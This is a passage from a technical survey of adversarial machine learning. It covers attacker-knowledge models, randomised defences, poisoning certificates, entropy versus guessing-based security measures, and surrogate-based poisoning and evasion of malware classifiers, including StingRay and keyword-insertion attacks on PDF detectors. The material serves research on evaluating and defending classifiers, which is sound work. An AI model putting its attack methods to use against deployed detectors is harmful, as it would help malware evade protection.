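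An evaluator can also include the draws in θ, so that a perfectly informed attacker knows them in advance. This makes a big difference for diffusion-based purification, a defence that adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, ideally along with the attacker's changes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces the fall in estimates of one such defence's accuracy under attack. Its designers reported 70.64% on a standard set of small photographs. Other researchers got 46.84% using expectation over transformation with full gradients. When the attacker also knew the draws, accuracy fell to 16.8%.

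Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, proposed this last kind of test. They point out that it can be realistic, because computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and an attacker who knows the seed can reproduce them. They tested a version of the defence that makes random draws both when adding noise and when removing it. This version kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the draws for adding noise, and lost most of it only when the attacker knew the draws for both steps.

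The inequality for unknown systems also holds for draws, so an attacker who chooses an attack after seeing the draws does at least as well on average as one who chooses before. Some of the gap between 46.84% and 16.8% therefore comes from knowing the draws. The rest may come from a poor search. Liu and Wei attribute the whole gap to the difficulty of finding good attacks under randomness, and count robustness as genuine only if it remains when the attacker knows the draws. Their approach makes sense for a defender whose seed might leak. If the draws are secret, some of the extra accuracy is real protection, but these two figures do not show how much.

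Expectation over transformation remains a standard test. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that randomly rescales a classifier's output scores and tests it against an attacker who repeats each query up to ten times and averages the answers. This attacker succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence and 70% against two others, but less often against the new one. Widening the range of the random scaling made the attack harder because the attacker needed more queries to average it out.

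*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a randomised image classifier kept 76.10% accuracy against an attack that averaged over five random draws at each step, compared with 86.81% on unaltered images. To check the white-box results, it also reports attacks built on a separate model. Given what happened with purification, an attacker who knew the draws might do much better.

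### Certificates against fully informed attackers

A certificate avoids the problem of weak searches by approaching V(θ0) from above. It is a proof that no attack in Ω can gain more than some number U. For any attack B by any attacker with the same capability:

g(B; θ0) ≤ V(θ0) ≤ U

Researchers who certify models against poisoning assume a fully informed attacker so that the guarantee also covers attackers who know less. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and initial parameter values, and all the training settings. At each training step, they compute an interval for each parameter that contains every value a permitted change to the data could produce. If a prediction is the same for all parameter values in the final intervals, no permitted attack can change it.

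In one test, a classifier of eye scans was fine-tuned on a new class of images, some of which an attacker might have mislabelled. Even if 20% of the new images in each batch had false labels, the guaranteed accuracy was no worse than the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

However, U can be much too high, because the intervals allow every parameter to take its worst value at once, which may be impossible for any single attack. For a model with ten parameters and 128 training points, where one label might be flipped, the widths of the final intervals added up to 339.7. An exact description of the whole training process reduced the total to 15.3, but took 54 minutes to solve instead of two seconds.

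Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, calculate V(θ0) itself. They write the attacker's choices, the training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Each poisoned dataset the solver finds shows that a certain amount of damage is possible, and the solver also computes a limit that no attack can exceed. When the damage from the best dataset found equals that limit, the attack is provably optimal and the perfect-knowledge result is a true upper bound.

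So far this works only for very small problems. The experiments used models with a single linear layer. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best attack only if the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With more flips, it still gave a valid upper bound, but could not show that any attack reached it.

Both methods assume the model's starting values and the order of the training data are fixed, so θ0 includes the random seed. The guarantee covers an attacker who doesn't know the seed, but it applies only to that training run. If the developers retrain the model with a different seed, they need a new certificate.

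Attackers may also watch a model as it learns and adjust their poison accordingly. Watching adds nothing if the attacker can predict the entire training run, but many systems keep learning from new data, such as user ratings, that even a well-informed attacker cannot foresee. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that earlier certificates did not cover this kind of attacker because they assumed that all poisoning happens before training begins. Their attacker sees the model's parameters w after every update, before choosing the next poisoned data point z. They admit this may seem unrealistic, but note that attackers can sometimes work out a model's hidden parameters from its predictions alone.

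Their certificate uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. If ℓ(w) is the damage in state w, and w′ is the state after the next update, then:

long-run average damage ≤ max over w and z of { ℓ(w) + E[λ(w′)] − λ(w) }

One can think of λ as damage stored up for later. The expression in braces is the current damage plus the expected increase in stored damage. Over a long run, the changes in λ cancel out, so the average of the expression equals the average damage. The average damage therefore cannot exceed the largest value the expression takes in any single step. Any λ gives a valid bound, so the defender can look for the λ that gives the lowest bound. Bose and colleagues do this for mean estimation and for linear classifiers. Their guarantee assumes that each new data point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, and that the attacker's points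 stay within a set range.

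## What entropy says about uncertainty, and what it leaves out

Biggio and colleagues use the entropy of μ to indicate how uncertain an attacker is, but the attacker's problem is to maximize expected gain, and entropy does not appear in it. An extra bit of entropy may reduce the attacker's expected gain a lot, a little, or not at all.

### Bits of entropy and lost gain

Claude Shannon introduced entropy, written H(μ) for an attacker's distribution μ, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) describes the kind of attacker it suits, one who can ask yes-or-no questions of the form "is the secret in this set?" This attacker does best by splitting the remaining possibilities into two equally probable sets each time. The entropy is then the average number of questions needed, or slightly less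 than that average if the possibilities don't split evenly. With eight equally likely systems, the attacker needs three questions. Most attackers on learning systems can't ask such questions and must choose an attack while still unsure.

To find what this costs them, compare two attackers in the two-system example. One chooses an attack knowing only p, the probability of system 1. The other finds out which system is real just before choosing, and so gains 10 or 8, an average of 10p + 8(1 − p). The difference between their expected gains is the gain lost to ignorance:

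E[max g] − max E[g]

| p | Entropy (bits) | Expected gain if told the system first | Expected gain if not told | Gain lost to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.971 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 0.8 |

The entropy is the same at 0.4 and 0.6 because it depends only on the probabilities, not on which system each belongs to. The lost gain differs because an attacker gains more from recognising system 1 than system 2. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the attacker becomes less uncertain but the lost gain grows, because they still choose attack c and expect 6 while the informed attacker's average gain keeps rising. Entropy peaks at 0.5, but the lost gain peaks at 0.6, where attack a becomes as good as c.

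Entropy is the gain lost to ignorance in one particular task, where the attacker states a probability for every system and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability they gave to the real one. An attacker who knows the system receives no penalty. Alvim and colleagues note that an uncertain attacker does best by stating μ itself, with an average penalty of exactly H(μ). Entropy would therefore be the right measure for an attacker whose job was to make forecasts, but poisoning a malware collection is a different task with different gains.

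### Settings on a continuous scale

Some settings, such as the height at which an analyst cuts a clustering tree, can take any value in a range. For these, the usual counterpart of entropy is differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over a probability density. If the attacker's belief about a setting is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, its differential entropy is:

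h = ½ log₂(2πe σ²)

This is 2.05 bits when σ is 1, −1.27 when σ is 0.1, and −4.60 when σ is 0.01. Each tenfold narrowing removes 3.32 bits, so h falls to minus infinity as the curve shrinks towards a single point. It passes through zero when σ is about 0.24, even though the attacker still doesn't know the setting. Biggio and colleagues' remark that a Dirac measure has "null entropy" is therefore true only of discrete entropy.

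Shannon's paper connects discrete and continuous entropy by dividing the continuous range into many small cells and treating each as one outcome. An evaluator can do the same, adding up the attacker's probability in each cell and applying the discrete formula. A Dirac measure then has zero entropy however narrow the cells are. For any other belief, the entropy depends on the cell width. The Gaussian with σ = 0.01 has about 5.4 bits with cells 0.001 wide and 8.7 bits with cells 0.0001 wide.

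Differential entropy also depends on the scale. Measuring a setting in millimetres instead of metres adds about 10 bits, although the attacker's knowledge has not changed. A change of units shifts every attacker's entropy equally, but switching to a logarithmic scale, which is common for training settings, can reverse a comparison between attackers. Suppose one attacker thinks a setting is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 10, and a second thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 100. Their entropies are 3.17 and 4.32 bits, so the second attacker seems more uncertain. For the base-10 logarithm of the same setting, the entropies are −0.28 and −3.37 bits, so the first attacker seems more uncertain.

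Cells of equal width don't solve this, because cells that are equal on one scale are unequal on the other. It makes more sense to put two settings in the same cell if every attack does equally well against both. In the malware experiment, the cut had to produce between 2 and 25 groups. With cells defined this way, there are at most 24 results to be unsure about once the rest of the system is fixed, so the entropy is at most 4.6 bits, however precisely one measures the height.

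### Bits that protect nothing

Suppose the analysts' software also has a secret seed, which has 1,024 equally likely values and determines only the order in which the groups appear on the screen. Each combination of system and seed is a separate element of the knowledge space, so at p = 0.5 the attacker's entropy rises from 1 bit to 11. But the seed does not affect the attacker's gains. The attacker still chooses c and expects a gain of 6, which is 3 less than it would expect with full knowledge. Reporting 11 bits of uncertainty would therefore make the system look far better protected than it is.

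Evaluators can also count the same uncertainty twice. For the spam filter trained on one of two equally likely datasets, adding the entropy of the data to the entropy of the weights gives 2 bits, but there are only two possible systems, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Adding the entropies of a system's parts gives the correct total only when the parts are independent, and otherwise the sum is too high.

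Even uncertainty about something that affects the secret may not reduce the attacker's chance of guessing it. In *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions*, the secret is one of two passwords, and the attacker has 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two equally likely users chose it. If one user always picks the first password and the other always picks the second, a single guess succeeds half the time, but it would always succeed if the attacker knew the user. If the second user instead picks the first password nine times in ten, the attacker should guess the first password whoever the user is. Knowing the user would then not improve the guess, although the attacker still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the user.

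The answer changes if one password is worth more to the attacker than the other. *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions* considers a second attacker, for whom the second password is worth 9.5 times as much as the first. Without knowing the user, this attacker guesses the first password, for an expected gain of 0.95. Knowing the user would raise the expected gain to 0.975, because guessing the second password is slightly better against the less predictable user. So whether uncertainty protects a system depends on the attacker's goal, which entropy leaves out.

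### Confident but mistaken attackers

An attacker who is certain of the wrong system also has a Dirac measure and zero entropy. In the two-system example, an attacker certain of system 1 would choose attack a and gain nothing if the analysts used system 2. An attacker who thought the two systems equally likely would have one bit of entropy and gain 6.

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue in *Belief in Information Flow* that certainty and accuracy are separate properties of a belief. In their example, a password is A, B or C. An informant has told the attacker that it is A, so the attacker gives A a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, which is 0.16 bits of entropy. The password is really C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy has risen to 1 bit, so a measure based on uncertainty would imply that the attacker had learned nothing.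 They propose measuring accuracy by the distance between belief and truth. When one possibility is true, this distance is −log₂ of the probability that the attacker gave it. It falls from 6.64 bits to 1 when the first guess fails.

An evaluator could report −log₂ μ(θ0) alongside the entropy. This would show when an attacker is confident but mistaken, though it still does not account for the attacker's goal. If system 2 is real, attackers at p = 0.7 and p = 0.9 score 1.74 and 3.32 bits on this measure, but both choose attack a and gain nothing.

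Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone (2016), in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, measure a mistaken belief by what happens when the attacker acts on it. In one example, a secret number is 0 or 2 with probability 0.49 each, and 1 or 3 with probability 0.01 each. An attacker who is sure the number is even, but has no idea whether it is 0 or 2, has 1 bit of entropy and guesses correctly 49% of the time. Another attacker, who is 95% sure the number is 1 and gives the remaining 5% to 3, has only 0.29 bits of entropy but guesses correctly 1% of the time.

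Hamadou and colleagues prove that no belief gives a better chance of success than the true distribution. They also find that a wrong belief doesn't reduce that chance if all values of the secret are equally likely, since every guess is then as good as any other. More evidence doesn't always correct a mistake, because an observation that fits the wrong belief can strengthen it.

### Measures based on guessing

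Information security researchers ran into these problems earlier, when they tried to measure how well a system protects a password or key. Two of the measures they used are based on guessing.

Min-entropy is for an attacker with a single guess, who will choose the likeliest possibility:

H∞(μ) = −log₂ max μ(θ)

Guesswork, or guessing entropy, is for an attacker who can keep guessing and finds out each time whether they were right. They do best to start with the likeliest system and work down the list. If μ₁ is the highest probability, μ₂ the next, and so on, the average number of guesses is:

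G(μ) = 1·μ₁ + 2·μ₂ + 3·μ₃ + …

Two attackers with the same Shannon entropy can score very differently on these measures. Suppose the first attacker considers 2,048 systems equally likely. The second assigns a probability of 1/2 to one system and divides the other half equally among 2²⁰ (about a million) others.

| Attacker's belief | Shannon entropy | Min-entropy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
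| 2,048 equally likely systems | 11 bits | 11 bits | 1,024.5 |
| One system at 1/2, about a million sharing the rest | 11 bits | 1 bit | about 262,000 |

The second attacker is far more dangerous if they get one attempt, since they will be right half the time. If they have to keep guessing until they find the system, they will need many more guesses on average than the first attacker, because half the time they must search the long list.

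The same disagreement can reverse a comparison between two defences. Hamadou and colleagues discuss two versions of a program that handles a random secret number. For a 64-bit secret, the first version reveals the whole number when it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the last nine bits. By Shannon entropy, the first leaves the attacker slightly more uncertain on average, at 55.8 bits compared with 55. But an attacker with one guess succeeds about one time in eight against the first version, and one time in 2⁵⁵ against the second.

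Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, worked out how far Shannon entropy determines guesswork. If the entropy is at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses is at least:

G ≥ ¼ · 2^H + 1

For 11 bits that is 513 guesses, which both attackers in the table exceed. Entropy gives no useful upper limit on the average number of guesses. Massey constructed distributions with very low entropy and a high average by giving nearly all the probability to one possibility and spreading the rest over an enormous number of others. If a million systems are possible and the likeliest has a probability of 0.9998, the entropy is less than 0.007 bits, but the attacker needs 101 guesses on average. The first guess is nearly always right, but the average is high because the rare exceptions typically take hundreds of thousands of guesses.

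Guesswork is harder to calculate than entropy because it requires sorting all the possibilities by probability. Andersson (2014), in *Exact Probability Distribution versus Entropy*, tested some shortcuts on random words from a ten-letter alphabet with unequal letter probabilities. The formula (2^H + 1)/2, which is exact when all words are equally likely, overestimated the guesswork for words shorter than 11 letters and underestimated it for long ones. For 20-letter words, Massey's bound was about a tenth of the actual guesswork. The same problem would arise for a learning system with many independent settings, because each setting acts like a letter. Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues (2021) derive sharper bounds of Massey's kind for evaluating side-channel attacks, which recover secret keys from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Guesswork is a standard measure in these evaluations,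 but Shannon entropy is easier to compute for large keys.

Min-entropy also helps to show what low Shannon entropy does guarantee. Let m be the highest probability in μ, and R the difference between the largest and smallest gains possible. An attacker who simply uses the best attack against the likeliest system loses nothing if that system is real, and at most R if it isn't. By the attacker's own reckoning, their expected loss is therefore at most R(1 − m). Min-entropy is never higher than Shannon entropy, so m is at least 2^(−H), and:

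gain lost to ignorance ≤ R(1 − 2^(−H))

In the two-system example, R is 10, so an attacker with 0.469 bits of entropy has an expected loss of at most 2.8. The actual expected loss is 1.0 at p = 0.1 and 0.8 at p = 0.9. If the entropy is low and the attacker's beliefs are sound, a defender cannot count on much protection from the attacker's ignorance. High entropy doesn't guarantee protection either, because all of the uncertainty may be about settings like the display seed.

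### g-vulnerability and the value of information

Instead of adding a new measure for every kind of attacker, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the evaluator specify what the attacker wants. The result is the g-vulnerability, or best expected gain, which in the notation of the 2013 clustering paper is:

V(μ) = max over A′ in Ω(A) of Σ μ(θ) g(A′; θ)

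The guessing measures are special cases. If an attack is a single guess that gains 1 when right and 0 when wrong, V is the probability of success and −log₂ V is the min-entropy. If the attacker instead chooses the order in which to try the systems and loses one unit per try, the smallest expected loss is the guesswork. In later work on axioms, Alvim and colleagues proved that every non-negative, continuous, convex measure is the g-vulnerability for some gain function, so the framework is as broad as it could reasonably be. Privacy researchers Rebollo-Monedero, Parra-Arnau and colleagues reached a similar position in *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (2011). They treat privacy as the error an attacker makes in estimating a secret, and recover Shannon entropy and min-entropy by scoring that error in different ways.

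Alvim and colleagues allow only gain functions for which the vulnerability V is finite and never negative, since a negative vulnerability would be hard to interpret. The gain function of an attacker who wants to hide samples in a clustering breaks this rule, because it is minus a distance. If the gains have a lower limit, adding a large enough constant to all of them solves the problem without changing the best attack or the gain lost to ignorance.

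The convexity of V explains why free information never lowers the attacker's expected gain. Suppose the attacker is about to receive a clue. Clue y will arrive with probability q_y and change their distribution to μ_y. If they interpret clues correctly, the new distributions average out to the old one:

μ = Σ q_y μ_y

Let B be the best attack under μ, before the clue arrives. Its expected gain can be split up by clue:

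V(μ) = Σ_θ μ(θ) g(B; θ) = Σ_y q_y [Σ_θ μ_y(θ) g(B; θ)]

Each expression in square brackets is the expected gain from using B after receiving clue y. The attacker may by then have a better attack available, so the expression is at most V(μ_y). Therefore:

V(μ) ≤ Σ q_y V(μ_y)

In other words, the attacker can always ignore the clue and act as they would have without it. The proof holds only if getting the clue uses none of the attacker's resources and leaves Ω unchanged. An attacker who uses five of their 25 samples to probe the system has only 20 left for the attack and may end up worse off.

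In the two-system example, suppose a clue is equally likely to move an attacker from p = 0.5 to 0.2 or to 0.8. Their expected gain becomes 6.4 or 8, an average of 7.2, so the clue is worth 1.2. A weaker clue that moves them to 0.45 or 0.55 also reduces their entropy, from 1 bit to 0.993, but is worth nothing because they still choose attack c in either case.

The guarantee holds only on average, and a particular clue can leave the attacker with a lower expected gain and higher entropy. Suppose an attacker at p = 0.9 has a 3/4 chance of learning that system 1 is real and a 1/4 chance of dropping to p = 0.6. If p drops, their expected gain falls from 9 to 6 and their entropy roughly doubles. If they learn that system 1 is real, their expected gain rises to 10, so the average over both outcomes is still 9.

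Alvim and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast V can change, which is useful to an evaluator who knows μ only roughly. With two systems, an error in p changes the best expected gain by at most the size of the error times the widest range of gains for any one attack. Attack a has the widest range here, from 0 to 10, so an error of 0.05 in p changes the best expected gain by at most 0.5.

### Distributions over distributions

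Before a clue arrives, the attacker does not know which distribution they will hold afterwards. They can describe the possibilities with a hyper-distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. In the first clue example above, the hyper-distribution gives probability 1/2 to the distribution with p = 0.2 and 1/2 to the one with p = 0.8.

Hyper-distributions can also distinguish two situations that a single μ treats as the same. Suppose one company tossed a coin once to choose between system 1 and system 2, and has used the chosen system ever since. Another company tosses a new coin before each clustering. An outsider has p = 0.5 in both cases, with 1 bit of entropy, and expects 6 from attack c. An insider who knows everything each company has already decided can expect 9 against the first company but only 6 against the second. The hyper-distribution for the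 first company gives probability 1/2 to each of two Dirac measures, while the one for the second puts all its probability on the even split.

*Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions* calls the first kind of protection security by aggregation, because it lasts only while the attacker cannot tell the cases apart. The second is security by strategy, which survives if the attacker learns how the defender chooses. To separate the two, the paper divides the expected gain of an attacker who knows only the average by that of an attacker who will learn the strategy in use. For the first company the ratio is 6/9, so learning the company's choice would raise the attacker's expected gain by half. For the second it is 1, so learning the choice would not raise the expected gain.

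Attackers may also learn part of the strategy. A larger password example has six users with different habits, two from each of three regions. The attacker has one guess at which of two passwords is in use. An attacker who knows only the average habits of all six users succeeds 54% of the time. Knowing the user's region raises this to 61%, and knowing the exact user raises it to 74%.

*Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions* proves that distributions over hyper-distributions add nothing to the measurement of how vulnerable a secret is. If an attacker has to act immediately, only the average of the hyper-distribution affects their expected gain, so the single μ in Biggio and colleagues' formula is enough to choose an attack. An evaluator needs the full hyper-distribution when the attacker might learn more before choosing.

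## Limited knowledge represented by one surrogate

Later researchers did test attackers with limited knowledge, but mostly without the averaging that the 2013 formula requires. They gave the attacker a single stand-in for the unknown system and let them attack it as if it were real. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, kept the knowledge space Θ from the clustering paper but dropped the distribution over it. They studied feature selection, in which an algorithm decides which of many measurements a classifier will use, and they described each attacker by one element of Θ:

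θ_PK = (D, X, h, L)

θ_LK = (D̂, X, h, L)

PK and LK stand for perfect and limited knowledge. D is the training data, X the full set of features, h the feature-selection algorithm, and L the criterion it minimises. D̂ is surrogate data from the same source as D. Each attacker looks for the attack in Ω with the highest gain against their own θ. The evaluator then tries that attack on the true system, trained on D.

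### A point estimate of the system

In the 2013 formula, the attacker with limited knowledge has a Dirac measure at θ_LK instead of the true system θ0, and so is certain of the wrong system. An attacker who relies on such a point estimate, or single best guess, never hedges. In the two-system example, attack a gains 10 against system 1, attack b gains 8 against system 2, and attack c gains 6 against either. An attacker who copies system 1 will choose a, and one who copies system 2 will choose b, so neither will choose c. If the systems are equally likely and the attacker tosses a coin to decide which to copy, their expected gain is 4.5, compared with 6 from c.

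If an attacker knows only where the data come from, the distribution μ should give each possible dataset the probability that the source would produce it. A surrogate dataset of the right size is one random draw from that distribution, which the attacker then treats as certain. Averaging the attack over several surrogates would recover some of the distribution.

A wrong guess can still be good enough. Suppose that, for every attack in Ω, the gains against the surrogate θ̂ and the true system θ0 differ by at most e. Let  be the best attack against the surrogate and A* the best against the true system. Then:

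g(Â; θ0) ≥ g(Â; θ̂) − e ≥ g(A*; θ̂) − e ≥ g(A*; θ0) − 2e

The first and last steps use the bound on the difference, and the middle step holds because the chosen attack is the best one against the surrogate. The attacker therefore loses at most 2e by optimizing against the surrogate instead of the real system. An attacker with none of the defender's samples can still lose almost nothing, as long as their own samples lead to similar gains.

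### Poisoning with surrogate data

Xiao and colleagues tested their two attackers on a detector of malicious PDF files. The detector counts keywords in each file's structure, which show what kinds of object the file contains. They had 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files and compiled a list of 114 keywords from the first 1,000. They then drew five training sets of 300 files from the rest, each paired with a test set of 5,000, and five more sets of 300 as surrogate data.

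They attacked three methods that fit a linear model while penalising large weights. LASSO penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which makes many weights exactly zero and so drops the corresponding features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which spreads the weight over more features. The elastic net combines the two penalties. The attacker adjusted one poisoning sample at a time, following the gradient of the model's error on the attacker's own data and refitting the model after each change.

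With 75 poisoning samples, or 20% of the enlarged training set, LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Feature selection degraded at much lower levels of poisoning. With less than 5% poisoning, LASSO's highest-weighted features overlapped with its original ones hardly more than randomly chosen features would. (Two random sets of 30 features out of 114 share about eight.) Xiao and colleagues found no substantial differences between perfect and limited knowledge on any of these measures.

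The attacker with limited knowledge still had as many files as the defender, from the same collections, and knew the features and the algorithm. The attacker also aimed to raise the overall error, which probably depends more on general patterns in the data than on particular files. The experiment is good evidence that keeping those 300 files secret would not have protected this detector, but theorists have since constructed LASSO problems in which seeing the actual data helps the attacker a great deal.

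### Evading a surrogate classifier

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) gave their attacker much less data in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. They also used a PDF detector that counts keywords, but their attacker altered malicious files after the detector was trained. This attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but not the training data or the trained model. The attacker trained a surrogate classifier on 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on, and looked for changes that would make the surrogate classify a malicious file as harmless. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing an object can corrupt a PDF.

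The attacker submitted the 100 files to the real detector and used its outputs as labels. In principle this helps the surrogate reproduce the detector's mistakes. Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the files' true labels, because the detector had misclassified almost none of them. The more accurate a detector is on ordinary files, the less an attacker gains by using its labels instead of the true ones.

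The experimenters set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. Attackers with perfect knowledge could almost always get past a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, by adding five to ten keywords. Attackers with a surrogate succeeded only slightly less often. Each attack used one surrogate, and the figures average the results from five surrogates for each detector. This averaging made the measurements steadier but did not help the attacker to hedge between surrogates.

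A second version of the attack made some allowance for the surrogate's errors. A classifier trained on 100 files is unreliable for files unlike any of them, and a search for low scores may lead there. The attacker therefore minimised:

ŝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here ŝ(x) is the surrogate's score for file x, with high scores meaning malicious, and the sum runs over n files labelled harmless in the surrogate's training data. The function k is large when x is close to one of these files, h sets how near x must be to count as close, and λ sets the weight given to closeness. The extra term, called mimicry, draws the search towards files that resemble harmless ones.

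Mimicry made attacks on the linear classifier less successful, but attacks on neural networks much more successful. It also helped attackers with perfect knowledge, who had no surrogate errors to guard against. Far from the boundary between the classes, the neural networks' scores were almost flat, so without mimicry the search often had no gradient to follow. Much of the improvement therefore came from a better search, and the experiment cannot separate this from any benefit of hedging against surrogate errors.

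### Varying each kind of knowledge separately

Both PDF studies hid the training data and let the attacker know the features. Security companies often do the opposite, according to Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, and rely on undisclosed features for protection. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a limit |
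|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features the attacker can see | A malware detector uses a secret reputation score |
| Algorithm | Which learning algorithm the attacker can use to build a surrogate | The attacker has to guess the size of a neural network |
| Instances | Which labelled training examples the attacker has | The attacker has 70% of the training set |
| Leverage | Which features the attacker can change | The attacker can edit an app's list of permissions but not its reputation |

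The first three are part of the attacker's knowledge, and the fourth is part of the capability set Ω. Suciu and colleagues recorded whether each attack worked on the attacker's surrogate and whether it worked on the real system, so their results show how far the attacker's forecast was from the actual outcome.

They first tested an existing evasion attack on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. They then hid the outer 32% or 62% of each image's pixels from the attacker. The attacks still usually worked on the surrogate but very rarely on the real network. Attackers who could see every pixel but had only 80% of the training images, plus some similar ones, succeeded about 19% of the time.

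Their own attack, StingRay, is a poisoning attack on one chosen target. To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, for example, the attacker takes harmless apps that already resemble it and adds a few of the malicious app's features to each. If the altered apps enter the training set labelled as harmless, the detector may learn to accept the target as well. In 1,717 attempts with full knowledge, StingRay succeeded half the time. Limiting which features the attacker knew or could change reduced its success the most. When the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the features, StingRay succeeded at most 12% of the time. It also did worse when the attacker could change only the features listed in an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components.

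However, these attackers' surrogates left out the unknown features, which amounts to being certain that the real detector did not use them. An attacker who suspected that other features existed could copy larger pieces of the target app and so include some of the hidden features. Suciu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes change secret features indirectly. Secrecy may therefore protect a system less than the 12% figure suggests.

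Against an image classifier, StingRay succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge, and less knowledge did not always lower its success rate. An attacker who could not see 66% of each image did about as well, and guessing the network's architecture wrongly made little difference. Attackers who could change only some of the pixels did better than those who could change all of them. As in the 2013 clustering experiments, such reversals are a sign of an imperfect search, so they are better evidence about StingRay than about the value of knowledge.

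Even the fully informed attacker's forecasts were sometimes wrong, because the attacker's θ left out the order in which the training software processed images. That order was unpredictable and changed the final network, which altered the poison's effect and the attacker's gain.

### Why attacks transfer

An attack transfers when it is built on a surrogate and succeeds against a different system. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain when this happens. Let ℓ(x) be the real classifier's loss on input x, which is high when the classifier is badly wrong, and let ∇ℓ be the gradient of that loss. A small change δ to the input raises the loss by about δ · ∇ℓ. An attacker who can move the input a distance ε does best to move it along the gradient. If they have only a surrogate with loss ℓ̂, they will follow the surrogate's gradient instead:

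δ̂ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Substituting this into the previous expression gives the effect on the real classifier:

increase in loss ≈ ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. For an attacker with perfect knowledge, the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the perfect-knowledge damage that the surrogate attack achieves.

For example, suppose an input has two features, the real gradient is (3, 4), and ε is 0.1. The real gradient has length 5, so a perfectly informed attacker raises the loss by 0.5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) is about 16 degrees away from the real gradient, which gives a cosine of 0.96, and its attack raises the loss by 0.48. If a surrogate lacks the second feature, its gradient can only lie along the first, so its cosine is at best 0.6 and its attack raises the loss by at most 0.3. If hidden features account for most of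 the real gradient, as they may have done in the FAIL experiments, the cosine will be much lower. The length of the surrogate's gradient does not matter, so a surrogate can be wrong about how steeply the real loss rises without weakening the attack.

The formula also contains ‖∇ℓ‖, the length of the real gradient, which does not depend on the surrogate. It tends to be smaller when developers use strong regularisation, a training penalty that favours simpler, smoother models. Demontis and colleagues found that such models were harder to attack than more complex models of the same type, whether or not the attacker had perfect knowledge.

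They identify a third influence, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point would vary if the attacker trained it on other samples from the same source:

variance = E_D[ℓ̂(x)²] − (E_D[ℓ̂(x)])²

E_D is an average over possible training sets. If the variance is high, a weakness that the attacker finds in one surrogate may be due to the particular data it was trained on. Averaging in this way reintroduces a distribution over datasets, but only to judge the surrogate, since the attacker still builds each attack on a single surrogate.

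To test these ideas, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The real and surrogate classifiers learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker could not query the real one. Strongly regularised surrogates generally produced evasion attacks that transferred better, and did about as well with only a fifth of the data. The same pattern appeared in Android malware detection, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to each app. But simple surrogates required the attacker to make larger changes to the input.

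These attacks transferred far better than the digit attack in the FAIL experiments, probably in part because the attackers had different goals. Demontis and colleagues' attacker used the whole permitted change to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible. The FAIL attacker wanted one particular wrong digit and changed pixels a few at a time. A change that only just fools the surrogate can easily fail to fool the real network.

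Poisoning differed somewhat, in that the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the real model. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing how strongly the defender had regularised it. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the damage from poisoning varies little between training sets, which makes the angle between the gradients more important. In a smaller test on photographs of faces, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly. Some surrogate attacks did more damage than the supposedly perfect-knowledge attack, because a smoother surrogate can make the search easier.

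An evaluator can calculate the angle φ and use it to compare surrogates without running any attacks, although a real attacker cannot, because φ depends on the gradient they do not know. The formula is reliable only when the change is small or the loss is close to linear, so it is a guide to which surrogates to try first.

### Clustering attacks after 2013

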